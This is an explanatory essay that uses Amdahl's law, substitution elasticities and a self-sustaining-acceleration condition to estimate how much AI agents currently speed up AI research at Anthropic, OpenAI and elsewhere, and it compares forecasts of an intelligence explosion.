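Suppose AI speeds up one part of a researcher's work enormously and leaves the rest alone. The rest then sets the pace. If a project takes one year, and AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the project now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* years, so the whole speeds up by a factor of

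1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about parallel computers in 1967.

| Share of the work sped up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

If AI speeds up only half of the work, the whole can go at most twice as fast, however good the AI is. The limit rises as AI takes on new kinds of work. Increasing the share of work that AI speeds up from 80% to 95% raises the limit from 5 times as fast to 20 times, so a field can see modest gains for years and large ones soon after.

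Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If that 26% had taken no time and the other 74% had gone no faster, the company would have sped up by a factor of 1.35. METR's central figures imply a larger effect from AI, but both sets of figures can be right because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

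The formula applies to one input at a time, but AI research has several layers of inputs. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, estimates that a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering produces only a 1.15-fold or 1.2-fold speedup in AI progress as a whole. The effect shrinks because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better methods, and better methods account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

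### What eight times as much code is worth

In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what this implies about research output, assuming researchers used to spend half their time coding.

Amdahl's formula assumes that every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, which can't be quite right here. If it were, Anthropic's code output could not have more than doubled either, because researchers would have stopped coding and moved to whatever was holding them up. An eightfold rise means that extra code can partly replace other work, or that people are writing a lot of code they don't need.

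Kwa begins with the first possibility. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At σ = 0 the two are like left and right shoes, and the higher σ is, the more easily one replaces the other. At σ = 1, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Other values of σ hardly change this:

| σ | Implied speedup in coding | Time now spent coding | Rise in research output per person |
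|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding far faster for them to produce eight times as much code. That frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speedup explains the same output. When output rises about eightfold, the overall research speedup is almost the same in both cases, which Kwa calls a mathematical coincidence.

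The second possibility matters more. If AI helps less with the most important code, the figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes 1.8 times as many lines for the same function, as METR's 2025 trial very roughly suggests, the figure falls to about 2. Kwa settles on 2.5 and says that others at METR disagree.

AI research needs compute as well as labour, so a researcher who gets 2.5 times as much done speeds up progress by less than 2.5 times. Kwa uses the same rule as Tadepalli, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, 2.5 times the labour makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress would take 3.5 times the labour. Kwa's July estimate, which is based only on code, is therefore close to what METR found in the autumn.

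The agreement does not hold in the next quarter's data. In its October securities filing, Anthropic reported that daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Under the simplest version of Kwa's model, that means 6.7 times as much research per person and a 2.9-fold speedup overall, near the top of METR's range. Unless Anthropic did speed up that much over the summer, lines of code have become a worse guide to research as they have become easier to produce.

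Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found the same gap outside the AI companies. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the upper figure, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra activity may have gone into better software, but downloads did not rise to match. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) examines a firm that had ordered its 802 developers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But developers propose changes early in the process, before the steps where Demirer and colleagues found that most of the gain disappeared.

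### OpenAI's uneven results

OpenAI has measured which parts of research its agents can do. In October 2026 they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* and press accounts of it break the results down by type of work:

| Task | Completed without help |
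|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models | 25% |

A rough calculation shows how such unevenness limits the overall speedup. Suppose a job consists of equal parts monitoring, launching and writing serving code, and each success saves all of the time while each failure saves none. The three parts then take 21%, 65% and 75% of their original time, and the whole job takes 54%, making it 1.9 times as fast. Serving code now takes up 47% of the remaining time, up from 33%. Making the monitoring perfect would raise the speedup only to 2.1. OpenAI expects this effect in its own work, where tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they fill more of researchers' time, according to Help Net Security's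 *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

The rise from 23% to 46% may overstate how much the models improved. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warns that changes in their choices could explain part of the rise. Researchers may have learned which tasks the agents do well. They could also have started handing over more ambitious tasks, in which case the figures understate the improvement. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

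The most important ideas still come mostly from people. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Another thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

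OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Under the rule that Kwa and Tadepalli use, a team that does as well with agents and 60% of its people as it would with everyone and no agents is getting a speedup of (1/0.6)^0.55, or about 1.3, from the agents. The answer about compute implies a speedup of (1/0.7)^0.45, or about 1.2. Both estimates are weak because the questions were hypothetical and the exponents are guesses. Still, the staff seem to value their agents far less than a twelvefold gain in productivity would suggest.

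### When progress would sustain itself

Whether AI's speedup of AI research is self-reinforcing depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI makes researchers more productive, but further improvements get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, as Bloom and colleagues found in other fields.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition. They write A for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of ability takes half as much compute to reach. By one measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss, A rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. They call the acceleration *self-sustaining* if A would grow at a rising percentage rate even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of compute. That happens when

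a + b × c > 1

All three terms are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another:

- *a* is the direct effect of A on the amount of new efficiency that researchers add each year. It is below 1 if improvements get harder to find.
- *b* is the effect of AI's capabilities on that same amount.
- *c* is the effect of A on capabilities.

The product b × c is the feedback through AI. Without this feedback, the condition fails in every industry where economists have estimated *a*, and studies suggest that it also fails in software.

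If the sum is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. If it is 0.7, each takes about 23% longer, and progress slows unless companies keep adding people or chips. The threshold of one works like the threshold for k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, but here researchers can try to estimate the terms. Even a fully automated laboratory could slow down if difficulty rises fast enough. This is a gap in the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion.

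Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. By the same rough estimate, the actual gain has been about 9% per point since companies introduced coding agents. These gains compound, so if the index rises 14 points a year, 9% per point multiplies productivity by a little over three in a year, while 15% multiplies it by about seven.

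By this estimate, AI research was below the threshold when they wrote in September. They based the 9% on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and METR's experience suggests such reports are unreliable. They think the figure has been rising. In a METR note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

METR's later finding of a near doubling at Anthropic does not contradict them, because Anthropic was adding staff and chips all year, and the condition is about what would happen without those additions. Progress can speed up for years while inputs and help from AI both grow, then settle at a new pace when the inputs stop growing. That acceleration would be large if the inputs grew for long enough, but it would not be a runaway process.

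The feedback could also stay narrow. AI might become very good at tuning training code and raising benchmark scores, which a program can check, without becoming much better at the wider range of work that people would pay for. AI research would then accelerate by its own measures while the effects elsewhere came slowly. The METR note considers this possibility and shortages of data, compute and experiments, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so it does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

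### Can better researchers make do with fewer experiments?

The term *b* depends heavily on compute for experiments. In principle, a laboratory can run millions of AI researchers at once, but they will compete for the same chips to test their ideas. If research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, adding researchers doesn't help once all the chips are in use.

Kwa's σ is useful again here, this time between labour and compute. If the two contribute equally at the start and compute stays fixed, then unlimited labour speeds up research by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)) when σ is below 1:

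| σ between labour and compute | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A modest error in σ is therefore enough to change the forecast from a doubling to an explosion. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, the estimate was well above 1, which means that labour could easily replace compute. In a second model, they measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models, and the estimate was near zero.

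Both models fit the data from the same few companies, and the choice between them depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. A company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many small experiments, but if its largest models have also grown tenfold, it can run no more large experiments than before.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that compute would stop a software-driven acceleration early on. In his view, better researchers could learn more from each experiment by choosing it well, catching bugs before it runs and stopping it once the answer is clear. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. He thinks economists' low estimates of σ, which mostly come from ordinary industries, are a poor guide to a laboratory with abundant and very capable AI labour.

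Gundlach and colleagues' results count against this view because the transformer's advantage was small at small scale and grew with compute. A laboratory limited to small tests might overlook the next idea of that kind. However, Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's training runs support Davidson's view. If the largest runs stay about the same size while the supply of chips more than doubles each year, companies can run many more experiments at full scale, and progress could speed up even under Whitfill and Wu's second model.

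METR found no sign that a shortage of experiment compute at Anthropic would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink.

### Two forecasts

Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years of November 2026. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but changed that estimate largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. If AI research is as easy to score as Patel argues, laboratories can train models on research itself, and AI will take over the parts that now slow down the rest.

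The growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's research gives this view some support. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how difficult the remaining work is. Bar-Hillel's warning about the last 20% applies here, because the tasks that people still lead may be the hardest for AI.

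In a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil had given reasons for this view in earlier work, including an April 2025 interview with Patel. In the interview, Erdil argued that improvements in algorithms have accompanied growth in compute and probably depend on it, so automating the researchers would not be enough. Erdil also argued that reasoning is a small part of what people do at work, and that each broad new ability has required a very large increase in compute.

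The events of 2026 have weakened the second argument more than the first. Models became much more capable that year, while most of Anthropic's training runs stayed below 10^26 operations. But the supply of chips for experiments also grew that year, so nobody has yet seen how fast methods improve without that growth.

The two forecasts are partly about different things. Patel's is about AI research, where success may be easy to score, while Erdil's median is about all work, including jobs that nobody can practise many times on a computer. They conflict most clearly on the next two years, in which Patel expects AI to equal the best AI researchers and Erdil thinks an explosion that goes beyond that is possible but unlikely. A slowdown in chip supply would be the best test. If Anthropic's index kept rising at its present rate while the company's research compute levelled off, Erdil's main argument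 would be much weaker. If the index slowed down with the chips, the 2026 acceleration would look much more like the result of a growing budget.
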